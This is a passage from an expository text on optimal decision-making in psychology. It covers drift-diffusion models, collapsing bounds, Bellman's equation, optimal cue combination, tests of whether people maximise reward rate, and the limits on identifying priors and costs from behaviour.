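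The optimal decision time is longest at intermediate difficulty, because easy decisions need little evidence and nearly hopeless ones aren't worth the time. With D at two seconds, the optimal mean decision time is 0.37 seconds when a = 1, but only 0.17 seconds when the evidence is ten times better and 0.09 seconds when it is ten times worse. *Speed accuracy trade-off under response deadlines* describes this pattern and lists the conditions behind it: the quality of the evidence stays the same within and across trials, the two answers are equally likely, and people may wait as long as they wish. Some people learn to set bounds close to these optimal values.

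### When trials differ

Many experiments break the first of those conditions. The consequences are mild if people can see what kind of trial is coming. Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2014), in *Learning to maximize reward rate*, considered a dot task in which a red or blue cross at the start of each trial shows whether the wait afterwards will be 500 or 1,000 milliseconds. The best policy has a separate bound for each colour. Each bound also depends on the other condition, because time spent on one trial is lost to the others, and that loss is greater when the other trials yield more reward.

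The evidence can also change in the middle of a trial. In *A martingale analysis of first passage times of time-dependent Wiener diffusion models* (2015), maximising reward rate in trials with two stages requires a different bound in each stage. If both stages must share one bound, the reward rate can have two peaks, and the best bound can jump as the task changes gradually. A researcher who considers only constant bounds may mistake the best one for the optimal policy, and a search that climbs towards the nearest peak may fail to find even the best constant bound.

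Neither case covers the experiment by Kira and colleagues, in which the share of drifting dots varied unpredictably. The observer had to work out how hard each trial was from the same evidence that indicated the direction.

A small change to the glimpses shows what difference this makes. Suppose that on half of the trials, glimpses are correct 75% of the time, as before. On the other half, the dots have no common direction, so a glimpse is equally likely to point either way, and the computer picks the rewarded answer at random. The person cannot tell in advance which kind of trial it is.

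The same lead now supports different beliefs at different times. If the first two glimpses agree, the direction they favour has a 72% chance of being correct. If the score is six to four after ten glimpses, the lead is still two, but the chance is only 61%, because so much disagreement suggests that the trial may contain no signal. The chance that it contains one is 56% in the first case and 28% in the second. When all trials had a signal, a lead of two meant 90% confidence however long it took to build up.

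The value of another glimpse depends on how much it is likely to improve the chance of a correct answer, so low confidence alone is not a reason to keep looking. At the start of a trial, one glimpse raises that chance from 50% to 62.5%. When the score is tied at five each, another glimpse raises it only from 50% to 54.8%. If each glimpse costs a twentieth of a reward, the person should look at the start but guess after ten tied glimpses, by which point the bound has shrunk to zero.

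### Bellman's equation

To find the whole policy, a researcher has to make this comparison for every situation that could arise, allowing for the fact that one more glimpse may lead to another. Bellman's equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, does so by defining the value of a situation as the reward one can expect from it under the best policy:

value now = the larger of (a) the expected reward for deciding now and (b) the expected value after a little more evidence, minus the cost of the time.

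The equation seems circular, because the value now depends on the value a moment later. The usual solution is to work backwards. The researcher chooses a time so late that waiting for more evidence could not be worthwhile, so the value at that time is the value of deciding. This determines the value of waiting at the previous step, and therefore the value of each situation at that step. The researcher repeats the calculation back to the start of the trial. The optimal bound at each moment is where deciding and waiting have equal value.

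If all trials are equally hard, what the person should believe depends only on the running total of evidence, however long it took to reach. For a given total, the comparison between deciding and waiting is therefore the same at every moment, and the bound stays fixed. If difficulty varies, elapsed time also provides information about how hard the trial is, so the bound generally changes over time.

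To maximise reward rate, the equation must also subtract the average reward rate for each second a trial lasts, because time spent on this trial is taken from future trials. The researcher does not know this rate in advance, and has to guess it, solve the equation, and adjust the guess until the average reward from a trial equals the average amount subtracted for its time. In the worked example with a = 1, an average trial earns 0.79 rewards and lasts 2.37 seconds. At 0.33 rewards per second, the amount subtracted is also 0.79.

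Bounds can also move for reasons other than varying difficulty. Baker, Griffith and Lepora (2022), in *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions*, note that collapsing bounds are optimal when there is a deadline. As the deadline approaches, answering on weak evidence becomes better than risking no answer. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Shrinking boundaries during sequences of sequential sampling*, researchers long assumed that bounds stay constant during a decision, and for some problems this is sensible. The article's example is a search of yearly death rates among doctors' patients for signs of a murderer, where passing time gives no reason to accept weaker evidence.

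Huang and Rao derived a policy for the dot task that allows for varying difficulty, because their observer holds beliefs about the strength of the motion as well as its direction. They argue that earlier modellers had to add a collapsing bound to the drift-diffusion model to fit the data, and that their own model needs no such assumption.

*Of monkeys and men* discusses how closely people's bounds approach the optimum and suggests that a moving bound may yield little more reward than a fixed one.

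### Choosing between things of different value

Answers in the dot task are right or wrong, but many everyday choices, such as between two lunch menus, are about which option is better, and the person gets whichever one they choose. The drift-diffusion model fits such choices well if the difference in value between the options drives the running total. This seems odd, because the model then predicts the slowest choices when the options are equally good, even if both are excellent and a quick choice of either would do.

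Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016), in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, worked out how a person should choose between two menus. They assumed that the true value of each menu comes from a normal distribution whose average and spread the person knows. The person never observes either value directly, but thinking about the menus provides noisy evidence about both, so the person has an estimate of each value at every moment. Each second of waiting reduces the total reward by a fixed amount. The problem as stated does not include a running total or bounds.

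If both estimates rise by the same amount, say one unit, deciding now becomes worth one unit more because the chosen menu is one unit better. Waiting also becomes worth one unit more, because the person will still end up with one of the two menus and further evidence is just as likely to change the estimates as before. The difference in value between deciding and waiting therefore stays the same.

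To prove this, Tajima and colleagues work backwards in time. At a very late moment the person should decide rather than wait, and the value of deciding rises by one unit when both estimates rise by one unit. If the value of the situation has this property at one moment, the value of waiting has it at the moment before, because the likely changes in the estimates do not depend on how high they are. The property therefore holds back to the start.

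If the two estimates are plotted against each other, the bounds are therefore two lines parallel to the diagonal where the estimates are equal. The person needs to track only the difference between the estimates, which can be computed from elapsed time and a single running total of the evidence for one menu minus the evidence for the other. This total drifts at a rate equal to the difference in true value. Tajima and colleagues thus derived a drift-diffusion model as the optimal policy, without assuming it.

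### Why the bounds collapse

When Tajima and colleagues solved Bellman's equation numerically, the two bounds moved closer together over time and eventually met, because evidence becomes less useful as it accumulates. Suppose the variance of the true values is 1 and the noise in the evidence has a variance of 1 per second. After t seconds, the person's remaining uncertainty about each menu, measured as a variance, is 1/(1 + t). The first second reduces it from 1 to 0.5, but the tenth reduces it by less than 0.01. Late evidence hardly changes the estimates, so it is unlikely to change the choice, while the penalty for each second of waiting stays the same.

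This resembles the case of the tied glimpses. Some pairs of menus differ greatly in value and others are nearly equal, so a person who is still undecided after a long time probably has a nearly equal pair.

Whether a bound collapses depends on which quantity it applies to, so two researchers could describe the same policy and disagree about whether its bounds collapse. In the same example, if both menus have the same average value beforehand, the estimated difference is the running total divided by (1 + t). A constant bound of 2 on the running total corresponds to an estimated difference of 2 at the start, 1 after one second and 0.2 after nine seconds. Tajima and colleagues point out that even a diffusion model with constant bounds has collapsing bounds in terms of estimated value.

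The goal affects how fast the bounds close. If people make many choices in a fixed period, waiting also takes time from later choices that could earn rewards. The bounds then close faster than for a single choice, and faster still when menus are good on average. People should therefore choose faster at a restaurant known for excellent menus, but not when they expected ordinary menus and two happen to be excellent. If the reward is for correctly identifying the better menu, as in a perceptual task, the average value of the menus makes no difference and the bounds close more slowly. They plausibly close more slowly because picking the slightly worse of two similar menus then loses the whole reward, whereas it loses little when people simply get the menu they pick.

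If the experimenter fixes the number of choices instead of the total time, choosing faster does not lead to more rewards. Tajima and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people took surprisingly long to choose between two foods they liked. The participants made a set number of choices with no time limit, and received one of their chosen foods at the end. Their slowness would have been wasteful if they were trying to maximise reward rate, but they had no incentive to do that, so it may have been reasonable.

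### When the difference is not enough

The argument for parallel bounds fails if the satisfaction, or utility, that an option gives does not increase in proportion to its value. Tajima and colleagues considered utility that levels off at high and low values, using the hyperbolic tangent. The difference in utility is then 0.76 between options worth 0 and 1, but only 0.03 between options worth 2 and 3. Choosing carefully therefore gains little when both options seem good, so the bounds should be closer together, and the person has to keep track of both estimates. The best policy then looks more like a race model, which keeps a separate total for each option until one reaches a bound. A diffusion model might still do nearly as well if the options cover only a moderate range of values, over which utility is close to a straight line, though Tajima and colleagues did not work out how much reward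 it would lose in general.

The optimal policy also depends on the form of the time cost. *Magnitude-sensitive reaction times reveal non-linear time costs in multi-alternative decision-making* (Marshall, Reina and colleagues, 2022) compares a constant cost per second with geometric discounting, in which each moment of delay multiplies the value of the reward by the same fraction. Researchers of animal behaviour often assume such discounting, because a competitor may eat the food or a predator may interrupt the meal. Under discounting, the same delay loses more value when the reward is larger, so the optimal policy is to choose faster when the options are better, even when utility is proportional to value.

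Correlations can make a standard diffusion model suboptimal even though the optimal bounds on the estimates remain parallel. The values of two menus may rise and fall together, for example because a better cook is working that day, while the noise in the evidence is correlated in a different way. The best way to combine the evidence then changes over time, but a standard diffusion model adds it up with constant weights.

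### More than two options

With three possible directions of motion, two numbers are needed to describe the observer's belief, because the three probabilities must add up to one. The belief therefore moves within a triangle instead of along a line, and the bounds become curves that cut off the corners, where one direction is nearly certain. With four directions, the bounds become surfaces inside a tetrahedron.

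Wald's test can be extended to several options, but its exact optimality does not carry over. Baker and colleagues explain that the extended test is known to be optimal only in the limit as the error rate approaches zero. In general, the best bounds are curved and change with time. A rule based on the leading option's lead over the next best can therefore produce a different choice from one based on its lead over the average.

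Baker and colleagues simulated observers with bounds of several shapes, none of which changed with time, and looked for the shapes with which the observers earned the most. They found a family of quite different bounds that did about equally well, whereas with two options there is a single best bound. Some of these constant bounds produced behaviour that looked as though the required evidence fell with time. Because the researchers searched only a limited set of shapes, the true optimum may lie outside this family. Even so, an observer with several options may have many good policies, so a researcher who derives one should not expect people to use exactly that one.

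### Other ways to carry out the policy

A derivation like Tajima and colleagues' shows that a diffusion process can carry out the optimal policy for a stated problem. This helps explain why the same model fits both perceptual choices and choices between foods. It does not show that the brain contains such a process, because other processes can produce the same policy or nearly the same one.

One example is a network of two groups of neurons. Each group collects evidence for one answer, gradually loses what it has collected, and inhibits the other group. Holmes and colleagues show that if the loss and the inhibition are equally strong, the difference in activity between the groups closely follows a diffusion process. The network then behaves almost optimally, although it keeps two running totals and the optimal policy needs only one. The balance is essential because, as Zhang explains for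 a closely related model, when loss dominates, early evidence fades and the latest evidence has the most influence, and when growth dominates, the earliest evidence largely settles the choice.

A decider can also reach the optimal policy without solving any equation. In simulations by Khodadadi and colleagues, a learning model started with bounds that were too high and gradually lowered them by trial and error until it reached the optimum.

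The mathematics also applies outside brains. *Hunchback promoters can readout morphogenetic positional information in less than a minute* (2019) uses the same formula for mean decision time to model how a promoter, the stretch of DNA that controls when a gene is active, distinguishes between two concentrations of a molecule. Marshall and colleagues gave each of their slime moulds, which are single cells without neurons, three equally good sources of food. The moulds reached a source sooner when the food was richer, which is the direction the optimal policy with geometric discounting predicts.

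A system can even be tested for optimality without any knowledge of its process. *Testing Optimality of Sequential Decision-Making* (Dörpinghaus, Neri and colleagues, 2018) presents a statistical test for whether a system decides as fast as possible at its level of reliability. The test requires only the decisions, their timing and the correct answers, and uses relations between decision times that hold for Wald's test. For instance, in a diffusion model with fixed, symmetrical bounds, the evidence is equally strong whenever the total reaches a bound, so slow answers are as likely to be correct as fast ones. A system whose slow answers are less likely to be correct does not have that policy, but many different processes could pass the test.

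Tajima and colleagues recommend using diffusion models to predict behaviour but decline to predict neural activity from them. They note that it is still unclear how neurons represent accumulated evidence, and even less clear how they represent value. Their theory does identify the information a brain would need to follow the policy, and researchers can look for that information in neural recordings.

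## Testing people against the optimum without fitting

Deriving an optimal policy leaves some quantities unknown, such as how reliable a person's evidence is. In the strictest test, the researcher measures these quantities in one set of trials and uses them to calculate what an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the information a task provides, would do in another set. The researcher then compares this prediction with people's behaviour without adjusting anything. Research on how people combine information from different senses comes closest to this standard.

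### Combining sight and touch

Suppose a person judges the height of a small block by looking at it and feeling it. Both senses are right on average, but their errors have a standard deviation of 3 mm for sight and 4 mm for touch. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, and no height is likelier than another beforehand, the most precise estimate is a weighted average. Each cue's weight is proportional to its reliability, which is one divided by its variance:

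weight of sight = (1/3²) / (1/3² + 1/4²) = 0.64

weight of touch = (1/4²) / (1/3² + 1/4²) = 0.36

combined standard deviation = √(3² × 4² / (3² + 4²)) = 2.4 mm.

If sight suggests 58 mm and touch suggests 52 mm, the best estimate is 55.8 mm.

In this example, good precision is poor evidence that someone uses the right weights, because always weighting the two senses equally would give a standard deviation of 2.5 mm, barely worse than the optimum. But precision does help test a rival account of such data, in which people use only one sense on each trial. Their standard deviation could not be below 3 mm, however they chose between the senses.

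Ernst and Banks (2002) tested both predictions in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*. Observers looked at a raised ridge in a mirror through stereo glasses and felt it with thumb and index finger through force-feedback devices, so a computer could set the seen and felt heights separately. The observers first compared ridge heights by touch alone and by sight alone. To make sight less reliable, the researchers randomly displaced the dots that formed the picture, at four levels of noise from none to severe.

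These trials gave a threshold for each sense, the height difference at which an observer called the taller ridge taller 84% of the time. The threshold for touch was about 8.5% of the average height of 55 mm. For sight it rose from 4% without noise to 20% with the most noise. Thresholds are proportional to standard deviations, so they determine the predicted weights. The weight of sight should be 0.085²/(0.04² + 0.085²), or about 0.82, without noise, and should fall to about 0.15 with the most noise.

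In the main experiment, observers saw and felt two ridges in turn. The seen and felt heights agreed for one ridge and could differ by up to 6 mm for the other. Ernst and Banks worked out the height at which the consistent ridge seemed as tall as the conflicting one. For instance, if a ridge that looked 58 mm high and felt 52 mm high seemed as tall as a consistent ridge of 56.9 mm, observers gave sight a weight of (56.9 − 52)/(58 − 52), or 0.82.

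The measured weights fell as noise increased, much as predicted. The thresholds with both senses were also close to the predicted ones, which were lower than the threshold for either sense alone at every noise level. Noise varied randomly from trial to trial, so the observers must have set the weights during the one second that each ridge appeared.

The same rule accounts for an older finding called visual capture. People who grasped a square while seeing it through a lens that made it look rectangular perceived a rectangle, as if touch had no influence. On Ernst and Banks's account, vision dominates when it is much more reliable than touch. Their own observers relied mostly on touch when the visual noise was high enough.

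This is good evidence that people match the optimum, because a different threshold for touch would have required different weights, and the researchers could not have adjusted the prediction to fit. The sample was small, though (Ernst and Banks thank four observers by name). The match also doesn't show how observers arrive at the weights. Ernst and Banks described how populations of neurons could produce the right weights without calculating any variances.

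### When the weights are wrong

Researchers soon applied the test to other judgments. Helbig and Ernst (2007), in *Optimal integration of shape information from vision and touch*, tested shape instead of size, and others paired vision with hearing or with the sense of balance. Many found that people combined the cues near-optimally. Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, point out that these successes share some favourable conditions: trained observers, many trials, and cues that nearly agree. For vision and touch, Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) note that the near-optimal results came when the seen and felt objects were in the same place.

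In other studies, people have often departed from the rule. Rahnev and Denison collected cases in which people combined the cues but gave them the wrong weights. When Battaglia and colleagues asked people to locate something they could both see and hear, people treated vision as more reliable than it was. Rosas and colleagues found that people gave vision too little weight when judging the slant of a surface by sight and touch. People also tend to rely too heavily on hearing when they judge time.

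Other experiments found a more serious failure, in which participants did no better with two cues than with one. Children do not combine cues optimally until about the age of ten, which occasionally helps them. Adults merge two visual cues to slant so thoroughly that they can no longer recover either one, and children outperformed them in a task where the cues disagreed.

Some of these failures may reflect what people had the chance to learn. Observers in the slant experiment explored the surface with one finger, which people seldom do, so they may not have known how reliable that sensation was. In other tasks the errors of the two cues may not have been independent, in which case the researchers calculated the wrong optimum. People may also have doubted that both cues came from the same object. It is sensible to discount one cue when the two disagree strongly. Ernst and Banks kept their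 conflicts below 11% of the height.

Because the researchers measured the inputs separately, they can use the way a person falls short of the optimum to infer the cause. If precision improves but the weights are wrong, the person is probably combining the cues with a mistaken idea of their reliability. If precision does not improve, the person may not be combining them. Rahnev and Denison also warn that researchers in this field usually expect optimality and may under-report failures, so the share of published successes is a poor guide to how often people weigh cues well.

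### How cautious are people?

Tests of reward rate are harder to keep free of fitting. Researchers usually estimate the quality of a person's evidence and the height of their bound from the same choices and response times. They then calculate which bound would have earned that person the most and compare it with the estimated bound. They don't adjust the optimum to match the behaviour, but a mistake in the fitted model can distort both the estimated bound and the optimal one.

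Part of the theory needs no estimate of the evidence. The condition for the best bound and the formulas for errors and decision time can be combined so that a, the quality of the evidence, and z, the bound, both drop out. The result relates the error rate E to the mean decision time as a share of D, the rest of the trial:

decision time / D = 1 / [1/(E × L) + 1/(1 − 2E)], where L = ln((1 − E)/E).

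Someone who is wrong on 20% of trials should spend 19% as long deciding as on everything else in the trial (D), and someone who is wrong on 5% should spend 13%. The optimal percentage never exceeds about 19%, whatever the error rate. Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes (2010), in *Robust versus optimal strategies for two-alternative forced choice tasks*, describe the curve relating error rate to optimal decision time as parameter-free, and Holmes and Cohen (2014) recommend it for comparing people across tasks that differ in difficulty and timing. The researcher still has to estimate how long it takes to see and to move, since that time is part of D.

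In the third experiment by Taylor and colleagues, participants given no particular goal were wrong on about 18% of trials. Their median response time was 0.82 seconds, with one second between an answer and the next trial. If seeing and moving took 0.3 seconds, D was 1.3 seconds and the optimal decision time on the curve is a quarter of a second, about half the time these participants took to decide.

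Most experiments have found that people err towards caution. In *Do humans produce the speed–accuracy trade-off that maximizes reward rate?*, Bogacz, Hu and colleagues (2010) derived four predictions from the hypothesis that people maximise reward rate, but the data from all participants supported only some of these predictions. Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), summarising earlier work in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, report that about 30% of the participants were close to the optimum and the others were too cautious.

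Starns and Ratcliff compared age groups in studies published in 2010 and 2012. Young adults came close to the best bound in the 2010 study but were too cautious in most conditions of the 2012 study, where the next trial followed after 0.4 seconds. Older adults were further from the optimum in both. People also spent more time on harder trials, although Rahnev and Denison note that they needed to spend less time on those to earn the most. This is a worse failure than general caution because behaviour changed in the wrong direction.

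Practice and sufficiently specific feedback both bring people closer to the optimum. Balci and colleagues (2011), in *Acquisition of decision making criteria*, found that people at first favoured accuracy over reward rate. With practice they became approximately optimal in the easier conditions but remained too cautious in the harder ones. Evans and Brown (2017) gave one group only the result of each trial, a second group a summary after each block as well, and a third group both of these plus advice on how to improve. The third group came close to the optimal bound, though they were still slightly too cautious. Some of the usual caution therefore seems to come from not knowing that faster answers would increase the reward rate.

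Taylor and colleagues varied both feedback and instructions. In their first experiment, participants saw their reward rate after each block, and telling them to earn as many points as possible per minute made no clear difference. In the second, participants did not see their reward rate, and the instruction seemed to bring them somewhat closer to the optimum. Every group moved closer to the optimum over its twenty blocks, but the researchers caution that tired or bored people also answer sooner, so the change need not mean that anyone had learned the best policy.

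### Optimal on average

The timing of a task matters as much as practice does. Most of these experiments had short waits, which favour haste, so Evans and colleagues built a task that favours caution. They analysed 79 participants, who judged moving dots for points and waited 1.8 seconds longer for the next trial after an error than after a correct answer. They began too cautiously, but by the second half of the session their average bound was close to optimal.

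The group's average was close to the optimum because individual errors in opposite directions cancelled out. When Evans and colleagues compared models for each person separately, 24 people were too cautious, 24 were too hasty and only 21 fitted the optimal bound best. No single description was best for the other ten. For the group as a whole, a model that assumed everyone used the optimal bound did worse than any of the alternatives.

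Rahnev and Denison found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from a simpler task, in which 17 people judged which way a grating tilted. Groups in such tasks usually show little overall preference for either answer, as they should, but individuals were significantly biased in 57 of the 68 sessions. An average over people is therefore weak evidence of how any one of them decides.

The results fit a person who has a habitual level of caution and changes it only modestly, but they do not explain the habit. People may value being right for its own sake, or they may judge time poorly and prefer the error that loses less. Lack of motivation is a less likely cause, because people who only wanted to leave would answer too fast.

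*Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making*, a study of rats, reports that responding more slowly than the immediate optimum reduces reward at first but speeds up learning, which can increase total reward. The rats came close to maximising reward over the whole learning period. If people do something similar, their early caution is a mistake only when judged over a single session. Nobody has shown that this explains the students' behaviour.

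### Why good earnings are weak evidence about the bound

Some studies report how much people earned instead of where they set the bound, and people then look much closer to optimal because the reward-rate curve is flat near its peak. In the earlier example with a = 1 per second and D = 2 seconds, doubling the best bound triples the mean decision time and cuts errors by two-thirds, but lowers the reward rate by only about 10%. Halving the best bound lowers the reward rate by about 6%, even though the person then decides in a tenth of a second and is wrong on a third of trials. Every bound from about a third of the best one to twice the best one earns at least 90% of the maximum.

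The percentage also needs a baseline. Someone who guesses immediately in this example still earns 75% of the maximum, so a person who earns 90% is only about three-fifths of the way from guessing to the optimum.

In *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making*, Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues (2015) found this flatness in real data. Seven people judged whether they were moving slightly to the left or right of straight ahead, using a moving visual scene, the motion of their bodies, or both. All but one achieved more than 90% of their best available reward rate, while immediate guessing would have lost 25–30%. Yet their bounds were well below the optimum, so they decided too soon. In some conditions, one person should have watched until the display ended but did not. Participants in most other experiments decided too slowly, but their earnings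 could also make them look nearly optimal.

Flatness may even cause the errors, because a person who adjusts the bound by trial and error learns little where changing it hardly affects the reward. Drugowitsch and colleagues found that bounds were furthest from the optimum in the conditions where the reward rate was least sensitive to them, and near it where the reward rate was more sensitive. This suggests that people were improving their policy but stopped before reaching the best one.

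The same interpretation applies to the 99% that Kira and colleagues reported. To test the bound, researchers have to compare decision times and error rates with the prediction, or choose a task in which a wrong bound greatly reduces reward.

### Should researchers stop asking?

Rahnev and Denison reviewed eight classes of perceptual judgment and found reports of suboptimal behaviour in all of them. For example, when one answer is more often correct or earns more, people shift towards it, but usually not far enough. Doctors and airport screeners who search images for rare targets stop too early and miss too many of them, even with unlimited time.

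To count these cases, Rahnev and Denison had to assume that people adopt the experimenter's probabilities and payoffs. They admit that this is debatable, and they use the difficulty to argue against asking whether people are optimal at all. Someone who answers "too fast" may be avoiding boredom, and could be optimal once the payoffs include boredom. If researchers allow people their own priors, some prior will make almost any decision rule optimal. If researchers judge only the decision rule, even a person who closes their eyes and guesses is optimal, given the evidence that person has.

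Rahnev and Denison propose that researchers build "observer models" instead. These specify the noise in the evidence, the prior, the cost function and the decision rule, and researchers test each part with equal care, whether or not the rule is optimal. For example, slowly moving things look even slower at low contrast. A popular explanation is that the visual system expects slow motion, because most objects are still, and relies on this expectation when the evidence is poor. Later experimenters tested the expectation itself and found that fast motion at low contrast can look faster than it is, which the explanation does not predict. Researchers would have missed this if they had stopped once the first result looked optimal.

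In the reply *Credo for optimality*, Stocker agrees that sorting behaviour into optimal and suboptimal is not useful, but argues that assuming optimality is what produces good models. The assumption lets a researcher make a quantitative prediction for a new task before collecting any data, and Stocker sees no equivalent alternative. In another reply, researchers who study reward rate give an example. They used the optimum to guide the design of a simple neural network that adapts well when a task speeds up or slows down but fails to adapt when the evidence gets better or worse. They later observed the same pattern in people.

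Other commentators agreed more with Rahnev and Denison. Talis Bachmann doubted that any general model could cover the differences between individuals, and Hilary Barth and colleagues wanted to extend the criticism to judgments from memory. Christopher Summerfield and Vickie Li agreed that the question was badly posed but thought the review had left out a better one, namely why the distortions exist. They suggested that distortions help the brain encode information efficiently.

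The experiment by Ernst and Banks satisfies both sides. The researchers measured the noise in each sense, as an observer model requires, and then tested an optimal rule for combining the senses that could have turned out wrong. The two sides disagree about what to do after a prediction fails. Rahnev and Denison would consider that the decision rule may be a poor one. Stocker would look for a limit on the observer that makes the behaviour optimal after all, an approach open to Simon's complaint about convenient assumptions.

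Stocker's own example counters that complaint. People's judgments of orientation are often biased away from the most common orientations, whereas a standard Bayesian observer would be biased towards them. Wei and Stocker added the assumption that the visual system has limited capacity and uses it efficiently, and the revised model produced the observed bias. It also led them to a relationship between the size of a person's bias and how finely that person can tell stimuli apart, which they had not built the model to explain.

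## What a fitted policy leaves undetermined

Ernst and Banks measured the noise in each of two senses before predicting how people would combine them. Researchers often have no separate measurement of what a person expects, wants or finds tiring, so they estimate these from the behaviour they hope to explain, by looking for the priors, costs or utilities that would make it optimal.

If researchers choose a model's costs so that the observed behaviour comes out as optimal, a good fit is no evidence that the person optimises anything. The estimated costs may still be interesting, provided that the data could have singled them out. However, some important parameters of optimal-policy models are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would leave more than one possible value for them.

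### Expecting "left" or wanting "left"

Suppose someone doing the dot task tends to answer "left" when the evidence is unclear. Correct answers earn a reward and errors earn nothing. By Bayes's rule, the person should answer "left" when

P(evidence | left) × P(left) × R_left > P(evidence | right) × P(right) × R_right,

where R_left and R_right are the rewards for being correct. The prior and the reward matter only through their product. Someone who has a prior of 0.8 for "left" and values both rewards equally should answer "left" unless the evidence favours "right" by more than four to one. Someone who has a prior of 0.5 but values a correct "left" four times as much should do exactly the same. So should someone who has a prior of 2/3 and values it twice as much. These people make the same choice for every possible piece of evidence, so no number of trials can tell them apart.

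They still differ in what they believe before seeing any dots. One believes that "left" is 80% likely and another that it is 50% likely. If the dots go left and right equally often, feedback should gradually remove a preference that comes from a mistaken prior, but not one that comes from the rewards.

The match is exact when everyone sees the same evidence, but not when people decide how long to look. If each glimpse is correct 75% of the time and a correct "right" earns both people the same reward, then after one rightward glimpse, another glimpse is worth 1.75 times as much to the person who wants "left" as to the person who expects it. After two rightward glimpses, the ratio falls to 1.3. Response times can therefore help tell the two people apart. That information may disappear if the researcher also has to estimate the penalty for each glimpse and lets it vary from one glimpse to the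 next.

Acerbi, Ma and Vijayakumar (2014), in *A Framework for Testing Identifiability of Bayesian Models of Perception*, describe the same problem for tasks in which people estimate a quantity, such as a speed or a duration. The best estimate minimises

expected loss = Σ prior(s) × likelihood(s) × loss(s, estimate),

where the sum runs over every value s that the quantity might have. Multiplying the prior by any positive function of s and dividing the loss by the same function leaves the best estimate unchanged, and the likelihood can absorb such a factor too. A person who underestimates speeds may therefore expect objects to move slowly, or may simply mind errors about slow objects more than errors about fast ones.

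### Working backwards to the cost of time

Watching dots takes effort, but researchers can't directly observe the cost to a monkey of each moment spent doing it. They normally use Bellman's equation to find the optimal bound for a given cost. In *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012) instead took the bound from behaviour and solved for the cost to estimate it.

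Their data came from two monkeys, with 6,149 trials between them, and six people, with about 560 trials each. They first fitted a diffusion model whose bound could take almost any smooth shape over time but had to be the same for every strength of motion. In such a model, the decider's belief at the time of an answer equals the share of answers at that time that are correct. If 80% of decisions made at half a second are correct, the bound at half a second corresponds to a belief of 0.8.

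At the bound, deciding and waiting are equally good. The cost of waiting must therefore cancel out what waiting gains:

cost of the next moment = expected value after a little more evidence − value of deciding now − reward rate × length of the moment.

Drugowitsch and colleagues started by assuming that the decider would never wait longer than the longest decision in the data. They worked back from that time to the start of the trial, and adjusted the reward rate until the calculation was consistent.

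In the earlier example with tied glimpses, another glimpse raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.107 after a tie at one each and by 0.048 after a tie at five each. Someone who is indifferent between guessing and taking another glimpse therefore behaves as though a glimpse takes away 0.107 of a reward if the tie is at one each, or 0.048 if it is at five each.

For both monkeys, Drugowitsch and colleagues found a cost per second that stayed roughly constant at first and then rose steeply, after about 400 milliseconds for the first monkey and 650 for the second. The combined estimate for the six people was flat for about 200 milliseconds, dipped slightly, and then rose in nearly a straight line. This rise was about a fifth as large as the first monkey's and half as large as the second's. The researchers suggest that the cost may reflect the effort of paying attention.

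One feature of the monkeys' task is evidence for some such cost that doesn't depend on the reverse calculation. After a quick correct answer, the experimenters withheld the reward until a minimum time had passed, so answering before then didn't bring the next trial any sooner. Yet one monkey made 51% of its decisions before that time, and the other made 92%. If watching had no such cost, they gave up accuracy for no benefit. But they may not have learned that hurrying was useless.

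The shape of the cost curve is less certain, because the calculation fits a separate cost to the bound height at each moment. A bound that falls faster yields a cost that rises faster. Many different bounds can therefore be optimal for some cost curve, especially if the cost may be negative, which would mean that the decider benefits from watching. A constant cost is easier to refute, because one number has to fit the whole bound. Drugowitsch and colleagues found that neither a constant cost nor a cost of zero could explain the behaviour. Either the cost rises during a decision and the deciders respond optimally, or the cost does not rise and their bounds fall for some other reason.

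The calculation assumes the first of these. Drugowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence for it, namely that slower decisions were less accurate, as the optimal policy predicts when difficulty varies. The close fit to the response times is evidence about the bound, because the same bound had to work for all strengths of motion. It doesn't further support the cost, which the researchers computed from the bound afterwards.

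They also had to guess how much the subjects disliked errors, because the people's pay did not depend on their performance and the monkeys could not report their preferences. They tried penalties of zero, one and two times the reward for a correct answer. Each penalty gave a different cost curve that made the same bound optimal. The cost rose in every case, so its rise depends less on the guess than its exact level does.

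All four participants in the experiment by Kira and colleagues earned close to the maximum, but their bounds had different shapes, so working backwards from the bounds would give each participant a different cost of time. Part of an inferred cost curve may therefore come from differences between bounds that have little effect on the payoff and that a person had little reason to correct.

### When every behaviour is optimal

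A flexible cost of time can make many bounds optimal. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) states the more general point that every policy is optimal under some cost function if nothing restricts the function. The proof is to assign, in each situation, a utility of one to whatever the policy does and zero to everything else. Someone who answers "left" on Tuesdays and "right" on other days is then optimal, because only those answers have any utility. Assigning the same utility to every outcome also works, since no policy can then do better than any other.

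The result requires that utilities can depend on the action and the situation in any way. It does not hold if only correct answers have value and the researcher knows how reliable the evidence is. Suppose a person sees one glimpse that is correct 75% of the time and always gives the opposite answer. For that answer to be optimal after a leftward glimpse, the prior multiplied by the reward would have to be more than three times as large for "right" as for "left". After a rightward glimpse, it would have to be more than three times as large for "left" as for "right". No prior and pair of positive rewards can satisfy both.

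If the modeller can also choose the likelihoods freely, even this behaviour becomes optimal, because the modeller can assume the person believes that glimpses are usually wrong. Restricting one part of a model is therefore not always enough to rule a behaviour out.

The general result shows that calling a policy "optimal" rules nothing out until someone specifies which priors, likelihoods and utilities the model allows. It does not show that Bayesian models are empty, because it covers an unrestricted class of models that researchers rarely use. Ostwald and colleagues also point out that a cost function made up to fit a policy need not meaningfully explain the behaviour.

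### Goals and planning errors

So far we have assumed that people decide optimally and that only their goals and beliefs are in doubt. A researcher may also want to allow for mistakes. People's excessive caution in the dot task, for example, could reflect what they want or a mistake about time. The researcher might hope to settle the question by collecting enough data or by preferring the simpler account.

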